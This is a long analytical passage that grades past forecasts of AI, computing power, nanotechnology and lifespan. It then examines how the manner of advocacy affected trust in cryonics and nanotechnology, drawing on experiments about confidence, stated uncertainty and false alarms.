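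How accurate one passage in Kurzweil's book seems depends heavily on the reader. It begins with portable computers and ends with people wearing networks of tiny ones. A generous reader can count anything with a microprocessor as a computer and anything people carry as clothing or jewellery, and can accept a product as soon as a few examples exist. Phones, music players, wireless earpieces and bank cards with chips then all count as evidence for the prediction. A strict reader looks for the devices someone would have pictured in 1999.

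| Statement about 2009 | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| People mainly use portable computers | Right | Right |
| These are much lighter and thinner than in 1999 | Right | Right |
| Personal computers come in many shapes and sizes | Right | Right |
| They are commonly built into clothing and jewellery | Right | Wrong |
| Some with sharp displays are as small as a ring or a pin | Right | Wrong |
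| People typically have at least a dozen computers on or around their bodies | Right | Wrong |
| Those computers form a network | Right | Wrong |

The generous reader gives the passage 100% and the strict reader gives it 43%. The score also depends on how the reader divides the passage into predictions. A strict reader who counts the last four rows as one failed prediction gives it three out of four, or 75%, while one who counts the whole passage as a single prediction gives it zero.

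Armstrong's volunteers had the same problem with predictions that were split into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for a failed prediction because local roads hadn't changed. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, a scorer can count four mistakes instead of one.

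The strict reading better suits Kurzweil's own purpose, which was to help businesses with their timing. A company that had prepared for computerised earrings by 2009 would have been far too early.

Rennie's other complaint was that Kurzweil's clearest successes were not very original. Admirers often mention his 1990 prediction that ordinary people would use portable computers to reach a worldwide network of libraries and information services. He was extending something that already existed. The French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about forty commercial services together had 750,000 customers. Kurzweil was right that such services would spread, which plenty of people in 1990 doubted.

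### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them assessed every statement. More than half of the judgements were an outright "false". Only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true", so Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones.

The volunteers unanimously marked five statements false. The predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. The volunteers disagreed a good deal on many other statements, and words like "fully" and "everywhere" again made predictions hard to judge.

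Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019, but came true for a while in 2020 because of the covid pandemic. The technology had been available for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. A forecaster who extends a trend in technology can be right about what will be possible and still be wrong about what people will want.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is usually right but early. If he is always ten years early, the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should mostly come true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should mostly come true by 2039. The same corrections would move his date for a computer that passes the Turing test from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. Both dates look too late given what AI can do in December 2026, so one correction is unlikely to fit everything he wrote about.

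A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested a better pattern for the 2019 predictions. Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, but his software predictions were much more accurate. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had all arrived, though some only just in time. Few people in 1999 would have predicted them by extrapolating from the methods then in use.

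### Always twenty years away

The Singularity Institute also checked other people's predictions. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the results in *How We're Predicting AI*.

Armstrong first had to reduce each prediction to a single year. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that, and if the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint. Some phrases were ambiguous. Vinge's "within thirty years", from 1993, could mean a deadline of 2023 or a range with its midpoint in 2008.

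The predicted dates for AI varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years and showed no sign of converging. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs (39%). The pattern was much the same among the fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of which dated from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

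Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing to the forecasting of AI dates, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. As they acknowledge, two groups' guesses can be spread in the same way even if one group is more accurate. The comparison with failed predictions is also slightly unfair, because a recent prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date was very close. Still, the data offer little support for the claim that experts had special knowledge.

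One popular explanation for the cluster at twenty years is that the date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will be proved wrong in the middle of a career. People who always say "twenty years" will also be right eventually. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who gave that answer in 2010 will look prescient, though they may have reasoned exactly like someone who looks foolish for giving it in 1970.

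### The Maes-Garreau law

Another explanation is that forecasters predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The law is a more precise version of the charge that the singularity is a substitute for religion.

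Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If people had scattered their dates evenly over the sixty years around their deaths, with no thought of being rescued, about 17% would still have fallen in that ten-year window. The excess is about three predictions, so the data give the law very little support.

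The test could miss some wishful thinking, because someone who hoped to be rescued would be happy with any date before death and would probably prefer an early one. Detecting this would mean checking whether older forecasters expect AI sooner than younger ones do, rather than whether predicted dates cluster around the forecasters' deaths. The result counts against the law as Kelly stated it, but it can't show that hope influenced no one.

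### Why AI dates are hard to predict

Armstrong and Sotala expected a poor record before they looked at any data. Researchers who study expertise find that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Chess players and weather forecasters get this kind of practice. Someone predicting the first human-level AI faces a problem that has never come up before, and may wait decades for the answer.

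They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from many people doing a lot of work, and outsiders can predict it fairly well. Moore's law is the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out into a smooth curve. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody can say when one will turn up, especially if nobody knows what the idea is. The forecasters who compared computers with brains treated AI as grind, and most of them never showed that it didn't also need insight.

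### Other futurists, and a dispute over how to grade them

In 2022, Karnofsky wanted to know whether people are generally hopeless at predicting the distant future. He commissioned Arb, a small research group, to score predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction in eight weeks. Karnofsky reported that Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Almost all of these predictions were made at least thirty years ahead. He called this record "fine" and thought that if writers could do this well with casual predictions, more careful forecasts about AI deserved to be taken seriously.

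The programmer Dan Luu scored a different set of people that year, taken from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and rated their accuracy far lower. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Karnofsky had placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", based on Armstrong's results.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the predictions were graded. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked this prediction wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik had gone up eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that the passage was about a frail old aunt who retires to the Moon, and that Heinlein clearly meant travel for ordinary people. Heinlein also predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then agreed that it should have been marked wrong.

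A forecaster can also score highly by making cautious predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly makes conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. This is a good way to win bets, but someone using it in 1995 could have said little about superintelligence except that it wasn't coming soon.

Luu's more useful finding was that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, exaggerated facts to fit them, and never seriously reviewed their mistakes. The better ones knew their fields in detail and had changed their minds after being wrong. However, Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory and may have selectively remembered those who fit this pattern.

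Neither result is much evidence about AI in particular. A reader of Karnofsky's article objected that an AI able to automate science would be a far bigger change than anything the three novelists predicted correctly. Karnofsky's conclusion still holds, because he showed that long-range forecasts can have some value, which was all he needed to show.

### How the experts and sceptics did

The early advocates were often wrong, but a reader in 2000 or 2015 had to choose between them and other sources, most obviously AI researchers, professional forecasters and sceptics.

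In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing good Python code. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked their answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be possible by then, and judged that ten were. Progress had been faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

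The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where zero is perfect and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Levermore recalculated the score as if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to happen 1.5 times as fast, and both versions scored worse. He took this as a reason to trust their forecasts slightly more.

That may be too generous, because nine out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. Their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, so they did have some idea of which tasks would come first. He also rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score somewhat worse. Still, the survey shows that they judged the overall pace well in the short run, and gives much less evidence that they could predict when particular tasks would be achieved.

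The researchers' long-range answers depended on how AI Impacts asked the question. They gave a median of about forty years when asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of having arrived, but put the chance at only 30% when asked how likely it was to arrive within forty years. These answers conflict, so at least one of them cannot be what the researchers believed. It would be unfair to expect much more consistency from Vinge or Kurzweil.

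The forecasts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The 2016 group gave even odds that AI would generate and prove theorems worthy of top journals within fifty years. In December 2024 another survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those seven problems in September 2026.

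In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared the forecasts that various groups had made over the previous eighteen months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a person who heard them promise something in six months, and expected it in six to eighteen, would have done pretty well.

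Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. Even so, Todd predicted that the best AI would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The top score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

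One cause was a mistake about how test scores rise. At low scores, steady progress tends to multiply a score rather than add to it. A rise from 2% to 4% is then proportionally the same as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible, and forecasters who expected another two points guessed too low. Many of them, including Todd, also couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so they predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

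Todd's evidence covers only a year and a half and comes largely from test scores and revenue, which grew fastest. Forecasters were right to expect little change in economic output and employment. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Forecasters who were too cautious about 2026 are also not necessarily too cautious about 2045.

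AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which selects predictions differently, gives a very different impression. It follows twelve of the most prominent public claims. By August 2026 it had settled five and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

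Both accounts can be right. The loudest claims are extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures. Three of the four misses also had 2025 deadlines. A prediction that comes true a few months late counts on this scorecard as a complete failure, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Five results are too few to measure anyone's accuracy.

The sceptics have a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, when its leaders expected quick success. By any reasonable standard they were the ones to believe, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, since they were experts and Dreyfus was an outsider. But Dreyfus was right about their main difficulties, including how badly computers would cope with ambiguous language. Then he went too far. He wrote that computers might be close to their limit, and that nothing could be done directly towards making them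 intelligent. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

More recent sceptics have also dismissed predictions that proved correct. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true in little more than a year.

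The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another critic of AI hype, took a better approach to scepticism by dating and grading predictions of his own. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, with dates running up to 2050. In *predictions scorecard* (2019) he began grading them, and promised to do so every year and to leave the original text unchanged, including any typos. If Kurzweil had done the same, his critics would have had far less to argue about when judging the accuracy of his predictions.

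### The old dates in December 2026

The early advocates' predictions did very differently depending on the subject. The table takes each at its ordinary meaning.

| Subject | Forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Moravec (1988): a supercomputer matches the brain by 2010 | Came true, on his estimate of the brain |
| Computing power | Yudkowsky (1996): computers reach 10¹⁷ operations a second in late 2021 | Came true three years early |
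| AI | Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Failed |
| AI | Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Failed |
| AI | Yudkowsky (1996): the singularity in about 2025 | Failed |
| AI | Singularity Institute (2001): its AI exceeds human intelligence between 2005 and 2020 | Failed |
| AI | Vinge (1993): surprised if it comes before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
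| AI | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |
| AI | Moravec (1988): robots with human intelligence are common by 2038 | Open |
| Nanotechnology | Yudkowsky (1999): no later than 2010 | Failed |
| Lifespan | Kurzweil (2001): remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year every year within ten years | Failed |

The advocates were good at predicting steady, incremental progress, and their forecasts of computing power were excellent. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his higher estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁷ operations a second, between 2015 and 2024, and the American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018. Between the fastest computer of 1997 and Summit, speed doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between the two rates he had assumed.

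Every forecast of superhuman AI whose date has passed has failed, though one could be defended on a generous reading. In his abstract, Vinge predicted only that people would have "the means" to create superhuman intelligence, and one could argue that by 2023 they had the computers and basic methods but hadn't finished the job. Rennie objected to this sort of defence, and Vinge would not need it if superhuman AI arrived by 2030. Its arrival by then no longer looks far-fetched, since several careful forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Bostrom's only stated odds, below 50% for superintelligence by 2033, are harder to grade because a single event can't show that they were wrong, though they will look low if superintelligence arrives by then.

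The record on nanotechnology is much worse. In a 2000 strategy document, Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. It still doesn't exist. A well-calibrated forecaster will miss a 95% range one time in twenty, so the miss alone doesn't prove overconfidence. But Yudkowsky had based an argument for haste on that range. People who judged the advocates by this prediction in 2020 would have had good reason to ignore them about AI as well.

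Forecasts about lifespan have also been inaccurate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu found that the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil expected the rate to pass one year per year within a decade, after which people could in principle live indefinitely. By 2016 he was giving a date of 2029, eighteen years after his original deadline.

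De Grey's 2006 forecast that treatments to reverse ageing might work in mice within about ten years has not come true either, though he can say that the money never arrived. In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, gave their best estimates of when people would have indefinite lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that would copy themselves while consuming asteroids. Neither exists. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who reviewed these forecasts decades later, also read the group's old mailing list and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI risk the group had already covered by 1996.

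Pooling all these subjects into one score would therefore be misleading. The failed predictions in medicine and nanotechnology are good evidence that the advocates were too optimistic about technology in general, but AI, unlike the other fields, could make direct use of the one trend the advocates had predicted correctly.

Even if one of the open dates proves right, the reasoning behind it may not. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected AI to come from a small team with deep insights, not from huge companies with data centres. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out how the human brain works and then copy it to build a machine that could pass the Turing test. Engineers have got most of the way without doing either. If Kurzweil wins his bet in 2029, he will have been right about the year and the importance of computing power, but wrong about the method.

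## What nanotechnology, cryonics and experiments show about overclaiming and trust

There is no way to test whether more careful advocates in the 1990s would have led people to take AI risk seriously sooner. But two other causes with bold promoters, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, grew up in the same circle as the early AI advocates and can serve as comparisons. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Neither cause won over the scientists whose support it most needed.

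Luke Muehlhauser studied cryonics and molecular nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how a funder could help a young field such as AI risk grow. He knew the difficulty firsthand from running the Singularity Institute. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he noted that cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s, and that molecular nanotechnology had attracted little money or scientific attention in thirty years. He suggested that the advocates had partly caused this themselves, in three steps.

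Early advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for the general public and courted the media before they had done much technical work. This irritated established scientists, who saw an unproven idea getting more attention than their own research and wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of the neighbouring fields whose researchers they most needed to recruit, which were chemistry for nanotechnology and cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) for cryonics. The scientists then defined their profession in a way that excluded the advocates, which sociologists call "boundary work".

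### Cryobiologists against cryonicists

Most of what Muehlhauser says about the exclusion of cryonicists comes from one of them, Mike Darwin. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) describes himself as one of the "generals" in the conflict and warns readers about his prejudices. He quotes letters and minutes for some of his claims, but others rest on memory or on people he does not name.

Cryonicists and cryobiologists were on fairly good terms at first. Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and the cryobiologists who read the manuscript disagreed about it. One of them, Armand Karow, took research money from the Cryonics Society of New York and wrote a column for its newsletter. In July 1968 the society had to freeze its first patient with no notice, and its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave him practical advice. Rowe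 later became known for saying that believing in cryonics was like believing that hamburger could be turned back into a cow.

By about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign. Karow believed that his connection with cryonics had cost him a place on the editorial board of the field's journal. The measures then became much harsher:

- In the late 1970s Harold Meryman, president of the Society for Cryobiology, reportedly threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies. The company stopped supplying cryonicists, who had no reliable commercial source for nearly ten years. Darwin's informant was a manager there who wanted to stay anonymous.
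- In 1980 another cryobiologist wrote to the California board that regulated funeral directors, called cryonics a "cult", and asked for an investigation.
- In 1982 the society's members voted overwhelmingly for a bylaw that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation".
- In 1985 the society's board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists. The work was on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not on cryonics. The minutes give the reason that publication would be "detrimental" to the society.

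The society's *Bylaws* (1995) has a section on denying membership under the number that Darwin gives, which slightly supports his account. The society removed the bylaw in 2017. In 2018 it adopted a milder statement that calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and leaves the choice to individuals.

Muehlhauser's first step fits this history well. David Pegg, a leading researcher on organ preservation, complained that the media ignored his "valuable, serious work" in favour of "macabre lunacy". When Darwin showed slides of the freezing procedure to about fifteen people at a society meeting in 1981, officers reportedly worried about what would have happened if a journalist had been there. A few years later, one of the society's directors told its lawyer that any association with "body-freezers" would damage members' careers and might lead some to leave.

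The second step does not fit Darwin's account well. He says the cryonicists' criticism of cryobiologists was very mild until the mid-1970s and never personal, and that they became aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the boycott and the bylaw. If he is right, their contempt resulted from the exclusion rather than causing it. Darwin may well remember his own side as more polite than it was. But Muehlhauser relied on his account for the third step, so he needed a reason to set it aside for the second, and he gives none.

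Some of the hostility also had little to do with how the cryonicists argued. Darwin compares them with people paralysed by spinal injuries, who raised money for research into a cure that most doctors thought impossible. Researchers welcomed these patients, but the patients asked only for research, whereas the cryonicists were already freezing people and charging for it. Several cryobiologists told the cryonicists they would not object to cryonics if its supporters stopped freezing people and paid for basic research. Others disliked the aim itself. Meryman wrote in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing", so more modest claims would not have satisfied him.

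Two founders of the cryonics movement thought that large research grants would have bought the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence. In 1974 a cryobiologist offered to test the freezing methods then in use and look for better ones, but the cryonicists turned him down because they could not afford the work.

### Drexler and Smalley

Eric Drexler published a short technical paper on building with molecules in 1981. He reached the public with *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and published his full technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, only in 1992. *Engines of Creation* describes "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning molecules very precisely. It also warns that such machines would "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

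The best-known of these threats was grey goo, and fear of it spread well beyond Drexler's readers in the early 2000s. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating technology in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of self-replicating machines.

This alarmed Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon and had spent years campaigning for a national nanotechnology programme. He believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it, and that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which the two men debate the subject.

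Smalley wrote in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together in the right position, while ordinary chemical bonds kept the other atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, also work without fingers.

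Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them could not make anything chemically unstable in water, and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that molecules forced together will react, but usually not in the way anyone wants, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

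Smalley's objection about fingers was to a machine that Drexler had not designed. His final objection was much better, because Drexler had calculations but no working device. But Smalley, who had the more respectable position, also overclaimed when he said that "such an assembler cannot be built", because he had shown only that nobody knew how to build one.

He finished with an appeal to feeling, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students in Texas and read thirty of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the thirty writers assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

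Yet Smalley also wrote that reading Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own career in nanotechnology. He became the field's most influential scientist and Drexler's most damaging critic.

### Who got the money

The US government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Muehlhauser misdates it to 2003, writing that President George W. Bush created it that year and that Drexler was largely left out. On 3 December 2003, two days after the date on the Drexler–Smalley letters, Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), in which Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies.

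The open conflict between Drexler and chemists came only after 2000, when there was a large public programme to protect and grey goo had become famous. In November 1998, twelve years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's Foresight Institute held a conference with the Nobel laureate Steven Chu as keynote speaker and talks by some of the most prestigious chemists. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported that the meeting had "hit the scientific big time". If popular writing alone had turned chemists against Drexler, we would expect them to have stayed away.

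An earlier version of the 2003 bill ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for his proposal, was feasible. The final Act limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as water does when it freezes into crystals. According to a 2004 New Atlantis commentary sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president denied any plot and mocked Drexler's supporters as "denizens of their mom's basements".

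The two terms describe very different technologies. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so it works for small objects but fails for complicated ones. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of being misplaced, an object with 10,000 parts has a 37% chance of being perfect, but one with 100,000 parts has only about a one in 22,000 chance. Drexler's factories would need far greater precision or a way to remove errors.

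The New Atlantis complained that the change had made the study useless, since self-assembly was already in use. But the committee also considered the wider question. The National Research Council found Drexler's proposal hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of its central ideas in an experiment. It accepted that his arguments used established science, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. This was more or less the independent review Drexler had called for, but it did not give him a research programme.

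Congress did not pay anyone to build the machines Drexler proposed, but it was willing to have people study the dangers he described. The same Act ordered a study of responsible development that was to consider "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices". It also required the programme to take account of the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity".

The New Atlantis goes further, arguing that Drexler's vision won the money in the first place because no government would spend billions on stain-resistant trousers. It quotes a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". A few remarks by politicians are weak evidence for this. Smalley also said the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless, so Congress could have heard grand promises without Drexler. But if the argument is even partly right, a bold claim can bring a lot of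 money to a subject without any of it going to the person who made the claim.

### Whether the manner did the damage

A simpler explanation for the failure of both causes is that scientists doubted their central claims, with good reason. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler. Muehlhauser accepted that this explanation might entirely account for the slow growth. He said he was "very uncertain" whether the advocates' behaviour had made much difference, and that he had investigated these two cases quickly.

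The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because exclusion can keep a claim unproven. Darwin describes a well-known organ researcher whose supervisor threatened in 1981 to fire him unless he gave up his arrangements to be frozen. A field that scientists can join only in secret will produce fewer experiments, and its critics can then point to the lack of experiments.

A better test would be a group that was just as rude but had more usable ideas. Muehlhauser's review describes a group of American academics who applied economics to the law from the 1970s, although he does not use them for this purpose. One of them, Douglas Baird, recalled that his colleagues would study family law for six weeks and then write articles saying that everything the specialists believed was "100 percent wrong". The specialists would reply that they had been only 80% wrong. The newcomers got tenure, and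 by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one of the movement's training seminars.

These academics were at least as dismissive as Drexler was, but they already had posts in law schools and published in law reviews, where their opponents could answer them. Conservative foundations also gave them at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. So a group can survive showing contempt for a neighbouring field, but doing so is probably much more dangerous for outsiders who have no results and need that field's help to get any.

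### Confident speakers and their mistakes

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened if Drexler had been more modest, but researchers can run experiments that give different people the same message, stated with more or less confidence, and compare their reactions.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. In two experiments, witnesses who turned out to be wrong about something lost more credibility overall if they had been sure of it. After such a mistake, a hesitant witness could seem more believable than a confident one.

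This is a sensible way to treat witnesses. A listener might start out thinking that a speaker is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be someone who overclaims, whose predictions come true 30% of the time however sure he sounds. The table gives the probability that the listener should then assign to the speaker being well calibrated.

| Speaker's stated confidence | If the prediction comes true | If it fails |
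|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% | 75% | 13% |

A speaker who sounds very sure gains a little credibility when the prediction succeeds and loses a lot when it fails. A listener could therefore reasonably trust Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI less because the date he predicted for nanotechnology was wrong.

However, listeners can only punish mistakes they know about. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, studied how people choose between advisers. When people could see how accurate the advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When this information was missing or cost money, people followed confident advisers regardless of accuracy. They were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record.

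A forecast about AI thirty years from now is close to the second situation. Few of Kurzweil's readers would have checked even the predictions whose dates had passed. The penalty may come late and fall on someone else, as Yudkowsky feared it would after *AI 2027*.

In both sets of experiments, the speakers' mistakes are plain and the audience has no stake in the answer. Real audiences argue over whether a prediction failed, and supporters can excuse the failure. The experiments also measure what individuals think shortly after learning of an error, so they cannot show whether a profession or a government will still hold that error against a movement ten years later.

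### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Advocates often assume caveats will lose them their audience. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read an unqualified figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others read it with a numerical range or a statement that it might be higher or lower.

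People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. Verbal caveats caused most of the loss, and a range caused little. This somewhat supports Schneider's hope that scientists could be both effective and honest, and the practice of giving probabilities and ranges of dates instead of vague warnings. Garfinkel suspected that caveats might increase trust when the subject is strange, but the results do not show this. The figure was also an official statistic about the recent past, which is very different from a prediction that everyone might die.

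Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) came closer to that in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. A representative sample of Americans read forecasts of how much global warming would raise sea level. They trusted the scientists more when a forecast gave both a best and a worst case than when it gave a single estimate, but giving only the worst case did not increase trust. The benefit of the full range disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the total effect impossible to predict.

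People seem to accept a range of estimates more readily than an admission that no range is possible. This is awkward for anyone who warns about superintelligence, because a forecaster can honestly give a range of dates but must also admit that nobody knows how to put limits on what such a machine would do. Most of the early advocates' uncertainty could not be expressed as a range.

### False alarms

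Some warnings are worth giving even though most of them will be false alarms. Suppose that salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and that failing to salt them before a freeze causes $10,000 of damage. The town should salt whenever the chance of a freeze is above 10%. If it salts on a hundred nights with a 20% chance, about eighty will be false alarms, but every decision to salt will have been correct. A false alarm therefore proves overclaiming only if the forecaster said that the freeze was coming.

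In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to salt the roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Different groups received different rates of false alarms. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high, and also when it was very low, which a system can achieve only by failing to warn on some dangerous nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of a freeze made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

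Evidence from real disasters also suggests that repeated false alarms lead to more deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had proved false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were between 12% and 29% higher. They controlled for other differences between places and storms, though some that they could not measure may remain.

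People can learn how far to trust tornado warnings because tornadoes come back every year, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record that the warning had been correct. Anyone looking back at past predictions of the end of the world will therefore find that they all failed, whether the true risk was negligible or large. A public that judges such warnings only by their record will always distrust them, so advocates need other evidence that they are reliable, such as smaller predictions that people can check. Careless predictions on lesser subjects do more harm than they seem to, because they weaken that evidence.

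### Experiments on AI warnings

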